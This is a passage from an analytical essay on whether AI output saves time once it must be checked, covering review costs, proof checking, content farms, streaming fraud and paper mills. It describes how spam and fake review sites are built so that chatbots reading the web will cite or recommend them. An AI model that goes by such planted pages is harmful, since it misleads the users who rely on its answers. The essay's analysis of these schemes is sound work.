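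They then estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

If a user reviews the model's output and redoes the failures by hand, the expected time per task is M + R + (1 − w)H. M is the time the model takes, R the review time, H the time by hand and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%. With R at 109 minutes and H at 404, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. A user who checks this way finishes only 1.12 times as fast as the expert, while someone who uses GPT-5's output unread finishes 90 times as fast.

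An expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough does a little better. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes including the review, and 39% of attempts succeed, so the task takes 291 minutes on average and the expert works 1.39 times as fast as by hand. The two methods cut the cost of the work by factors of 1.18 and 1.63. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, both methods take longer than doing the work by hand.

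By the same formula, a model working at GPT-5's speed saves careful users time only if it wins on more than about 28% of tasks. At a win rate of 80%, an expert who tries the model once on each task would work about twice as fast. A model that won every time would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes, and any further gain would have to come from quicker reviews.

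Patwardhan and colleagues measured review time with monitoring software but only modelled the time spent redoing work. The review figure may be too high for ordinary work, because graders compared two or more versions of a task and wrote detailed reasons for their choice. The assumption about redoing is also harsh, because the expert must start over whenever the model's work fails to beat a professional's. Other experts who looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of these failures as bad or catastrophic. An expert who redid only those would need about 185 minutes per task and work about 2.2 times as fast.

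Other simplifications bias the estimate in GPT-5's favour. It leaves out the damage from catastrophic errors, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures. The prompts also contained all the context GPT-5 needed, and it did worse when the researchers shortened them. Win rates were highest on tasks that took under two hours and fell as tasks got longer.

### Work passed on unchecked

In an office, the person who checks AI output is often not the person who used the model. In September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", which they define as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received some in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time.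 Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues of the same rank, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them.

According to one BetterUp summary, recipients reported losing an average of 1 hour 51 minutes each time, about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work without AI. The researchers used these times and self-reported salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee, and roughly $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

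The employees estimated these hours themselves, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed. The definition of workslop also relies on recipients recognising that AI produced the work, which readers in the news experiment described earlier could not do, so muddled reports written without AI may well have been counted. The survey does not compare these hours with the time people lost to careless work before AI, or with the time that good AI-assisted work saves them. It suggests that workslop is common but cannot show that companies lose more from AI than they gain.

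*AI Debt* (2026) offers a way to account for such transfers. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that someone will have to repair later. AI debt is the obligation to fix output that someone produced faster than they checked it. It has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but someone other than the debtor often has to fix the output.

By BetterUp's averages, a piece of workslop that takes the recipient 111 minutes to deal with would have taken the sender about 91 minutes to do by hand. If the sender instead spends 6 minutes on a prompt and forwards the answer unread, the sender saves 85 minutes, but the two together spend 117 minutes on a 91-minute job. A survey that asked only the sender would record a 15-fold increase in speed.

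The time lost grows beyond the recipient's 111 minutes if nobody notices the problem at first. Once a manager has copied a wrong figure into a budget and two departments have planned around it, correcting the original report takes less work than correcting the budget and the plans. The paper's examples of people who lose time in this way include teachers, clients and judges, who may have to look for court cases that a model invented.

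The sender bears a low share of the error cost. *AI Debt* proposes several ways to change this, such as review gates, rules about when work counts as finished, and rights for the people who receive it. It also suggests automated tests for citations, which would make checking take less effort. The paper is a conceptual framework with a review of evidence from law, education, publishing and office work, and its abstract does not estimate the size of the debt.

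### When a machine does the check

Programmers have long left part of their checking to tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Running a test usually takes little human time, and a sceptical colleague can repeat it. But code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept into a project, review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had already been adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt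 without feedback, so these figures do not show what current models can do with a reviewer's help.

A test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, whereas a formal proof covers every case its statement describes. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Suppose a user wants to know whether the sum of two even numbers is always even. The user first writes this claim in Lean and defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k.

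The model then writes a proof. If a = 2 × k and b = 2 × m, then a + b = 2 × (k + m), which is twice a whole number. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel. This fairly small program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. If the model had written 2 × k × m instead of 2 × (k + m), the kernel would have rejected the proof.

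Whether the kernel accepts a proof does not depend on who wrote it or how confident it sounds. If a model hallucinates a thousand wrong proofs, the kernel rejects them and the user loses only computing time. The user has to trust the kernel but not the model. Experts can inspect the kernel, and anyone can run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, which shows whether the model assumed what it was supposed to prove.

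In November 2026 this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it using the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. Yet Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) used further computer checks to confirm both the result and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

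People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone defines a number as even if it equals 2 × k for every whole number k, instead of for some k. No number fits that definition, so the claim about sums of even numbers becomes true only because there are no such numbers to add. The kernel would accept a proof of it, but the proof would show nothing about actual even numbers. For the Riemann hypothesis, a reader has to check the statement and the definitions behind it, including that of the zeta function. This takes expertise, but far less time than following the whole argument. A deceptive user could still prove something trivial and present it as a more important result, but a reader who checked the statement could detect this.

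The same approach works for some software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse), sometimes after patching bugs it had found. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

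Users also have to read the statements of these proofs carefully, to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or show that the library calculates the right answers. Many questions cannot be put to a proof checker. Lean could confirm the arithmetic in the tap-water article, but somebody would still have to ring the water company about the laboratory result.

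### Which tasks are cheapest to check

The table orders tasks roughly by how much effort it takes a person to check the output, compared with doing the task by hand. None of these studies timed the checks on factual articles or long-range forecasts, so the positions of those two tasks are based on judgement.

| Task | Main check | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof written in Lean | Proof checker | Read the statement and its definitions |
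| Proof of a software security property | Proof checker | Decide whether the property and its limits are the right ones |
| Small code change with good tests | Tests | Review the design and look for effects elsewhere in the program |
| Professional report or spreadsheet | Expert review | Read all of it, which took 109 minutes for a 404-minute task in GDPval |
| Factual article on an unfamiliar subject | Sources and phone calls | Trace each claim, perhaps for as long as writing the article would take |
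| Long-range forecast or investment advice | The eventual outcome | Judge the reasoning now and wait, possibly for years |

The length of the task matters as much as the length of the check. In Glyph's example, a 30-minute check made the model useless for a 45-minute job. If the job takes 40 hours by hand, using the model takes only 72 minutes in total, even with the same check and half of the attempts failing. But few week-long jobs can be checked that quickly unless a machine does most of the checking.

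Knowing the subject helps less than one might expect, because experts spot errors sooner than beginners but also work faster without a model. In METR's first trial, using AI slowed programmers more on the tasks they knew best. Careful users therefore gain most on long jobs that they could not do quickly themselves and whose results a machine can test or prove. Careless users save little by skipping the check on such jobs.

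## What have content farms and search spammers gained?

Checking a factual article can take as long as writing it, but a content farm has little reason to check. Its income depends on how many advertisements its visitors load, and an invented laboratory result rarely changes that number. A farm therefore keeps nearly all the savings from using a model to write each article. Search spammers, who make low-value pages that rank in search engines or that chatbots cite, are in much the same position. But competing farms make the same savings, and most earn nothing until somebody visits.

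### How a farm turns articles into money

The operator first needs a web address, preferably an old one, because search engines tend to favour sites with a history and links from other sites. In March 2026 the advertising-measurement firm DoubleVerify described a network of more than 200 sites that it named AutoBait. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), many of the addresses had hosted legitimate sites until their owners let the registration lapse, and one was tied to a financial blogger who had died.

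AutoBait's operators left their instructions to the models visible in the sites' code, so Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) could publish them in *DV Exclusive*. For each slideshow article, the operators supplied a title and a number of slides. They told the text model to put the most shocking slides first and work fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph. An image model illustrated each slide with a picture meant to look like a phone snapshot. Several of the sample headlines concern health, such as "A sore that won't heal". The operators asked for accurate questions in trivia quizzes but never mentioned accuracy in the instructions for articles. There, they told the model to give readers "something they haven't heard before", which probably encourages it to invent warning signs.

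Each slide cost 4 cents, so even the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost only $2.24. Images probably account for nearly all of that, since generated text costs far less.

Visitors may then arrive from search results, recommendation feeds such as Google News and Google Discover, advertisements that the operator buys elsewhere, or links in a chatbot's answer.

Automated advertising turns these visits into income. When a page loads, an exchange auctions its advertising space to advertisers' software, which bids in a fraction of a second. Advertisers usually choose the kind of person they want to reach and seldom look at the page. An AutoBait slide could carry eight banners, which changed every few seconds.

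Suppose advertisers pay $1 per thousand banners shown. A visitor who looks at five slides loads at least 40 banners and earns the operator 4 cents, so the longest article pays for itself after 56 visits. Half an hour of checking by an editor at $20 an hour would raise that to 306 visits, and advertisers would not pay more for the checked article.

The price of a visitor can matter more than either cost. An operator who pays 3 cents per visitor keeps 1 cent and needs 224 visits to recover the $2.24. At 5 cents per visitor, the operator loses money however cheap the article was. A farm needs free or very cheap visitors, and using a model to write articles faster does not attract them.

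### Brown Brothers Media

Three Australian brothers founded Brown Brothers Media in 2020. The company is based in Singapore, but the brothers worked from Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap. It began with a limited number of sites, several of which the brothers had founded themselves. In September 2026 the news site Futurism published *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), a months-long investigation of the company. "Slop" commonly means low-quality AI-generated content.

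Former insiders told the reporters that the company had fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. Many of its writers had been gig workers in Southeast Asia, according to A.V. Club's *Read This*, so the saving on each article was probably modest. The larger change was in volume, as the sites came to publish many thousands of articles a month by the reporters' count. Writing 5,000 articles a month would take 50 full-time writers, each producing five a day.

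Harrison Dupré (2026) found in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company also bought more sites as it automated more of the work. Its purchases included *VegOut*, *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals*, an 11-year-old Dutch publication about start-ups for which it announced a six-figure price. At AutoBait's prices, $100,000 would buy more than 44,000 of the longest slideshows. The company was willing to pay six figures for *Silicon Canals* because the site already had a name, readers and a history with search engines, none of which a model can generate.

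The reporters found plagiarism, fabricated reporting and invented first-hand accounts on the company's sites, as well as fake authors with fraudulent credentials. The company admitted, to varying degrees, using AI to assist its writing, but Futurism concluded that much of the sites' content was entirely AI-generated.

The size of Brown Brothers Media's readership is less certain. In a May 2025 press release, the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, mostly through Google's search and Discover feed. Harrison Dupré and Christian warn that outsiders can hardly verify such a number. The figure also seems to predate some of the company's best-known purchases, since the founder of *VegOut* said in September 2026 that she had sold the site "last summer". A.V. Club repeats a comparison that puts the company above NPR and just below *The Washington Post* in monthly page views, but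 this presumably depends on the company's own figure.

The reporters saw the company's articles at the very top of the "For You" page in Google News, and *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) includes screenshots. The sites often ran many slightly different versions of one story, which crowded out other outlets' reporting. Google tailors the "For You" page to each user, so reporters who had spent months reading these sites may have seen them more often than most people. Still, the screenshots show that Google was recommending the articles to somebody, which is better evidence of reach than a count of articles.

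The sites' reach did not last. When the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of content. Google at first gave the reporters only a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. According to *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), from the Greek news site Madata.GR, the sites had vanished from Google News about two weeks after the investigation appeared, and even a search for their exact names no longer found them. By 30 September the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Most of its traffic seemed to have come from Google, so it could lose most of its readers at once. But this took two journalists months of work, and by then the sites had already collected the advertising income.

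### How fast the number of farms is growing

Counts of content farms vary widely with the definition. NewsGuard (2026), which rates news sites, works with Pangram Labs, which makes a detector of AI-written text. They count a site as an AI content farm if a substantial part of its content comes from AI, it does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. By March 2026 they had found 3,006 such sites and were finding 300 to 500 more each month.

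The total had more than doubled in a year. The current pace must be recent, because even 300 new sites a month would have added 3,600 over that year, more than the whole list. Some of the acceleration may come from the new detection system, which can find older farms that human analysts had missed.

A site can meet all three criteria without publishing anything false, though NewsGuard says these sites are often the source of false claims. In October 2025 one of them, "News 24", reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer, but Coca-Cola is not a Super Bowl sponsor. Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies had advertisements on the page.

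DoubleVerify counts domains with low-quality AI-generated content, including those that aren't news sites. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify found more than five times as many of these sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while traffic to them had quadrupled. The average site therefore had at least a fifth fewer visits than before, even in figures from a firm that sells protection against these sites.

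Monthly requests for advertisements on slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Each request offers space that advertisers may not buy. If they had bought all of it at the assumed price of $1 per thousand, the sites would have shared $834,000 in September. DoubleVerify's figures presumably cover only part of the market and real prices vary, but the sum is small for a category that had grown so quickly.

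Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that DeepSee, another company that tracks advertising sites, classified 221,194 domains as AI slop, up from 96,791 a year earlier. The newer figure is more than 70 times NewsGuard's total. All three companies sell data or tools for avoiding such sites, so they benefit when advertisers worry about them. Their counts differ so widely that only the upward trend is reliable.

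Other advertising figures are a reason for caution. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA* (2026) reports that the rate of fraud and invalid traffic fell sharply in the campaigns DoubleVerify monitored during 2025. Slop sites could still be multiplying, because invalid traffic comes largely from bots rather than from real people clicking through worthless slideshows. The fall also may not extend to campaigns that DoubleVerify did not monitor.

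This business predates generative AI. In June 2023 an association of US advertisers reported that 21% of advertising impressions (single displays of an advertisement) occurred on "made-for-advertising" sites, according to Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads*. ChatGPT was then seven months old, so people had presumably written or copied most of those pages. Some of today's AI content farms have probably replaced older farms rather than careful publishers.

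### AI text across the web

Studies that sample the web at large measure something different from these lists, and they find far more AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of a large part of the web. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detectors' known errors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

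AI's share of newly published English-language articles, however, levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026, according to counts by the company Graphite that Visokay and colleagues cite. The two findings are compatible. If half of new pages are AI-written and only a tenth of existing ones are, the total share will keep rising even though the share of new pages stays the same.

AI text grew fastest on sites that few other sites link to. The researchers sorted domains by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. In the top tier, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which is full of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two least-connected tiers held about 70% of all pages but accounted for 79% of the increase. Sites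 with few incoming links generally have fewer readers, so hardly anyone will probably see much of the new text.

He and Govindan (2026) come closer to counting farms in *DeGenTWeb*, because they look for whole sites that are mostly machine-written. Their software scores 15 pages from each site and combines the results, which is much more accurate than judging a single page. In tests, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. It classified 20.9% of sites that first appeared in the Common Crawl sample in early 2026 as mostly machine-written, compared with 2.0% of those that first appeared in late 2022. Across all the sites archived since 2020, the share was 7.3%.

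The true shares are probably higher, because the detector the researchers could afford misses text from many newer models. In September 2026 they made 67 sites with a newly overhauled commercial website builder, and the detector flagged none of them. These misses may also explain why the measured share of new sites had dipped from its peak of 25.0% in the first half of 2025.

A machine-written site may belong to a careful user. Many of the sites in *DeGenTWeb* advertise plumbers, heating contractors, clinics and other service businesses. A plumber who has a model write a page about frozen pipes can spot a mistake quickly, and has a reason to correct it before a customer follows the advice. The web-wide estimate also includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished. Neither study measured how many of the pages were accurate, so their figures cannot show how much of the growth came from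 careless users.

Some details do fit the business model of a content farm. He and Govindan found that 80% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60% of other sites. Only 3.1% of the machine-written sites offered subscriptions or asked for donations, compared with 8.6% of the others. The machine-written sites also used newsletter tools less often. Their owners seem to earn money from single visits and make little effort to bring readers back, so they lose almost no money when a reader is disappointed.

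The largest group of sites sharing an advertising account had 18 members, covering subjects such as recipes and home life, with one site entirely about eggs. Each site credited all its articles to its own fictitious author, and together the sites had more than 290,000 posts. The most credited to one author was 26,316, which would take a person writing ten a day more than seven years.

Another 32 sites carried no advertisements. They linked to sites that used SAPE, a Russian network through which people pay for links to improve their search ranking. The articles on these 32 sites are search spam. They are meant to influence search engines and do not need human readers, so their accuracy makes no difference to anybody who pays for them.

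He and Govindan also found that reused addresses, like AutoBait's, were common among machine-written sites in results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Of the 2,470 such sites they examined, about two-thirds had existed in some form before 2023. A third of those had been parked, nearly empty or dormant. One address had belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and now carried articles on topics from the weather to tattoos. Most of the rest had changed how they wrote. On those with enough archived pages to compare, the share of pages that looked machine-written rose from 5% before ChatGPT to 65% afterwards. These sites also seem to have started publishing faster, since the Internet Archive captured new pages from them at 2.3 times the earlier rate, while the rate for other sites fell to 0.7 times its earlier level.

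### Whether search engines send them readers

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site, and the share rose to 64% for the first twenty results. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written.

Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for the rest, and each site appeared in about as many results as the other sites did. Laboratory experiments that the researchers cite also found that some search systems tend to rank machine-written text above human writing, especially systems that use neural networks to match a question to a page. Older systems that match individual words did not show this tendency.

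However, the comparison covers only sites that reached the first twenty results. Suppose 1,000 farms publish an article on how to descale a kettle, and Bing shows 20 of them at ordinary positions. Those 20 appear to do as well as any other site, but the comparison leaves out the other 980, which have no visitors. A median position of 11 or 12 is usually on the second page of results, where few people look. The study shows that Bing does not reliably keep machine-written sites out of its results. It did not measure clicks, and Google may rank the same pages differently.

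There is less evidence on how long such sites keep their readers. Brown Brothers Media bought established sites and reached the top of Google News, but lost its place within weeks of being exposed. Cheaper operations can replace what they lose. Digiday describes networks that use advertisements for AI "girlfriends" to send people to pages full of paid search results. When people stop clicking on one advertisement, the operators can have a completely different set ready within hours. For these networks, generative AI lowers the cost of both writing and attracting visitors.

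### Pages written for chatbots

Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web, reading a few pages and combining what they find, which has given spammers another target. Publishers and brands now try to shape pages so that chatbots will use them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Flynn and Fischer link the growth of slop sites to this competition to influence what chatbots recommend.

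An advertising-funded farm gains little when a chatbot uses its article, because most readers never leave the chatbot. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports an analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette, which found that generative AI accounted for 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest US news sites. At that rate, a site with a million visits a month would get 4,000 of them from chatbots, worth $160 at the earlier figure of 4 cents a visit. Small farms may get a larger share of their visits from chatbots than large news sites do, but they also have fewer visitors.

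A seller could profit from spam sites that get no measurable web traffic. Suppose a company that makes water filters publishes 50 fake review sites, all of which rank its filter first. If a chatbot reads three of them and recommends the filter to a resident of the flooded town, the company may win a sale without anyone opening the reviews. The sites pay for themselves if they bring in a few extra customers. The lack of traffic also makes this kind of spam hard to detect in advertising data, and the available growth figures do not measure how often it works.

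### Music and 3D models

Some marketplaces have data on both how much AI content people upload and how much others use or buy. The clearest figures come from Deezer, a French music streaming service that has run its own detector since early 2025. It found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day at first and more than 50,000 by November 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The January and April figures in the table come from two later Music In Africa reports, *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

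| Deezer's report | AI tracks uploaded | Share of all uploads | Share of all streams | AI streams judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 a day | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 a day | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% (during 2025) |
| April 2026 | More than 2 million a month | 44% | 1–3% | About 85% |

A fraudulent stream is usually one played by a bot. If 85% of the AI streams in April were fraudulent, genuine streams of AI music made up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service. Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of streams is somewhat unfair to it, because uploads are all new while streams include decades of older songs. Most new songs by human musicians also get few listeners. Even so, AI tracks made up nearly half of new uploads and had almost no genuine audience.

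Fraudsters do not need an audience either. Deezer believes fraud is the main motive behind most of these uploads. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams. Suppose a service has $1 million to distribute for 250 million streams. A musician with 250,000 streams receives $1,000. If bots add 5 million streams of generated tracks, the fraudster collects about $19,600, and the musician's payment falls to $980.

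Bot plays are harder to notice when they are spread over thousands of tracks than when one song is played millions of times, and a model can generate the tracks. Deezer says that it removes the fraudulent streams it detects from its royalty calculations, so those streams earn nothing there. The same tracks may still earn money on services that detect fewer fraudulent streams.

AI music also accounts for only part of the fraud on Deezer. According to the January report, 8% of all streams on the platform were fraudulent. AI tracks had at most 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those were fraudulent. Fraudulent AI streams were therefore at most about 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of the fraud.

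CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, sells to game developers, film editors and owners of 3D printers, who can inspect what they buy. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Economy Has Spoken* that one in six models on offer was AI-generated, but these brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. So the average AI model earned about an eighteenth as much as the average human-made one. In the company's survey, 20% of buyers said they had tried AI and found it wasn't good enough. Only 4% of those who bought models for 3D printing said AI worked well.

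This is close to the opposite of Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers could not recognise quality. A buyer on CGTrader can look at a model before paying, and someone who prints a bad one soon finds out. Buyers are still willing to pay for human-made models despite the many cheap alternatives. Newer models have had less time to sell, which may account for part of the gap.

Sellers of AI-generated models may not be losing money, though. If a person takes two days to build a model and an AI tool generates one in ten minutes, the AI version takes about a hundredth of the working time, so it can be worth uploading even if it earns an eighteenth as much. This would explain why uploads keep growing despite poor sales. Each upload also gives buyers slightly more to search through, which takes up their time but not the seller's.

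### Who profits and who pays

Published estimates suggest that some farms make money, though few make very much. DoubleVerify could not determine the total income from the "girlfriend" advertisements, but it estimated that one network could bring in revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, Digiday reports. The operator has to pay for the advertisements that attract visitors out of that revenue. DeepSee's chief executive, Rocky Moss, had not seen brands' advertisements on the destination pages he tracks, which casts some doubt on how much those pages earn.

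AutoBait had generated tens of millions of impressions by March 2026, according to Nagornov and colleagues. At $1 per thousand, 50 million impressions would bring in $50,000, or less than $250 for each site. That could be enough for a small team with almost no costs, but it would have to keep finding new visitors and replacing sites that advertisers had blocked. Brown Brothers Media may have earned much more. It claimed 50 million page views a month, which at $5 per thousand would have brought in $250,000 a month before wages and the cost of buying sites, but both the claim and the rate are uncertain.

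Competition probably keeps most operators' profits low. Anyone can copy AutoBait's method for a couple of dollars a page, and a farm that finds a profitable headline soon has imitators. DoubleVerify's figures show traffic per site falling, as one would expect when new entrants compete for a limited number of visitors. Cheaper generation lets farms produce more without making the typical farm much richer. The operators who do well have something their rivals cannot generate with AI, such as a trusted old site or a good source of cheap visitors.

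Advertisers pay most of the cost directly. NewsGuard had earlier found 141 well-known brands advertising on AI content farms within two months. These companies buy space through automated exchanges and may never learn where their advertisements appeared. Checking placements, or paying a firm such as DoubleVerify to do so, adds a verification cost to every campaign.

Other publishers lose some of the advertising money, and sometimes their articles are copied too. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* describes how nbcsportz.com copied and rewrote articles from the sports site Bleacher Report and placed large retailers' advertisements next to them. Bleacher Report had paid for reporting that the other site could reproduce with only a prompt. An article that a careless publisher copies from a careful one may even be accurate, because the careful publisher has already paid to check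 it.

The number of readers that careful publishers have lost to farms is harder to estimate. Abu-Fadel reports that total traffic to the 50 largest US news sites fell by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026, and that CNN's visits from search fell by 61%. Over the same period, chatbots and AI summaries began to answer many questions directly, which could account for much of the decline. Farms may also have taken some of the traffic, as they did on the Google News pages that the Futurism reporters saw, but the totals don't distinguish losses to farms from losses to chatbots and summaries.

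WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that streaming services pay royalties from a finite sum, so every successful fraud leaves less for artists, labels and publishers. The individual losses are small and spread over many people, most of whom have no way to notice them.

Advertising and royalty figures don't measure the harm to readers. When someone with a sore that won't heal clicks through 40 slides of invented warning signs, the operator earns the same few cents whatever the reader does next. The reader may spend an evening worrying, or may decide that the sore doesn't match them and put off seeing a doctor.

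## What have paper mills and careless authors gained?

Unlike a content farm, which needs visitors, a researcher can benefit from a paper that nobody reads. Universities, hospitals and funding bodies often judge people by how many papers they have published and in which journals, since counting papers takes far less time than reading them. If a hospital requires doctors to have two publications for promotion, a worthless paper in a recognised journal counts as much as a good one.

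### What a paper mill sells

Paper mills are businesses that meet this demand. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, by members of the United2Act research group, describes them as covert organisations that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts. Clients can buy a whole manuscript or a place in a paper's list of authors, sometimes after a journal has accepted the paper. Some mills also deal with the editors, supply peer reviews (reports by researchers that help editors decide what to publish) and sell citations. Investigators linked one mill to 450 papers by more than 800 authors from 300 universities.

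According to *How to fight fake papers*, the price of a place in a paper's author list depends on its position and on the journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite the journal's articles. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* adds that the first and last places cost the most because they carry the most prestige. It also says that the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. By then the buyer no longer risks a rejection.

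Many buyers want to advance their careers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents at major hospitals in southwest China. Of those who responded, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. The share who had bought from a mill may be much smaller, because the figure covers all of these practices.

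Generative AI mainly reduces what a mill spends on writing. Mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare the articles, but some now have a model write them. The saving grows with the number of rejections, and journals reject most mill manuscripts, according to the *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors*. Suppose a writer costs $500 per manuscript and journals accept one in five. The mill then spends $2,500 on writing for every paper it places. If a model cuts the cost to $20 per manuscript, the mill spends $100. A mill that sends rejected manuscripts to other journals saves less, and mills must still pay publication fees and any bribes to editors.

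### Fraud before chatbots

Paper mills were thriving before ChatGPT. Estimates of their share of manuscripts submitted to journals between 2019 and 2021 range from 2% to 46%, so the true share was largely unknown. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* reports that by March 2021, investigators had listed more than 1,300 suspected mill papers, and journals had retracted 370 of them.

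To study how mills get such papers into print, Richardson and colleagues began with images that appear in more than one paper. If two papers on different experiments contain the same photograph of cells, at least one of the experiments did not happen as described. The researchers linked 2,213 papers through shared images, and almost 98% had appeared before 2022. Papers that shared images tended to come out in the same years and with the same publishers, as one would expect if mills placed them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of the linked papers.

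Some editors seem to have helped. At *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors who had handled 1.3% of all its articles but 30% of those it later retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that the journal retracted.

Businesses also sell access to journals. In January 2018 one of them, ARDA, listed 14 journals in which it could guarantee publication, and by March 2024 it listed 86. Scopus, a database that many institutions use to decide which journals count, later removed a third of the journals it covered on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. ARDA replaced the removed journals with others. One journal on its list, about HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. A language model can't generate access to a recognised journal, which is as valuable to a mill as an established web address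 is to a content farm.

Richardson and colleagues also combined several lists of suspected mill papers, 32,786 in all. The number published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubled every 15 years. They acknowledge that part of the trend may come from people looking harder for fakes. Their data mostly end by early 2024, and a paper usually takes months to publish, so chatbots can explain little of the growth. Another doubling since then would not be enough to show that AI was responsible. We would need to see faster growth than before, or errors that only an AI model is likely to make.

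AI may also make mill papers harder to detect. One of the lists consisted of papers with "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which come from software that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text. A language model can reword the same text fluently, so a mill that uses one leaves no such phrases. Screeners therefore look for other signs. *Fake publications in biomedical science* proposes a set of red flags. A preprint described in La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) found 1,655 records that credit academic work to apparently fictitious authors. Some fakes are found by luck. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* tells how the data scientist Elle O'Brien checked who had cited her and found what looked like a rewritten copy of someone else's preprint. That paper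 led her and her colleagues to a network of fake articles, though it was unclear who benefited from them.

### Formulaic papers from real data

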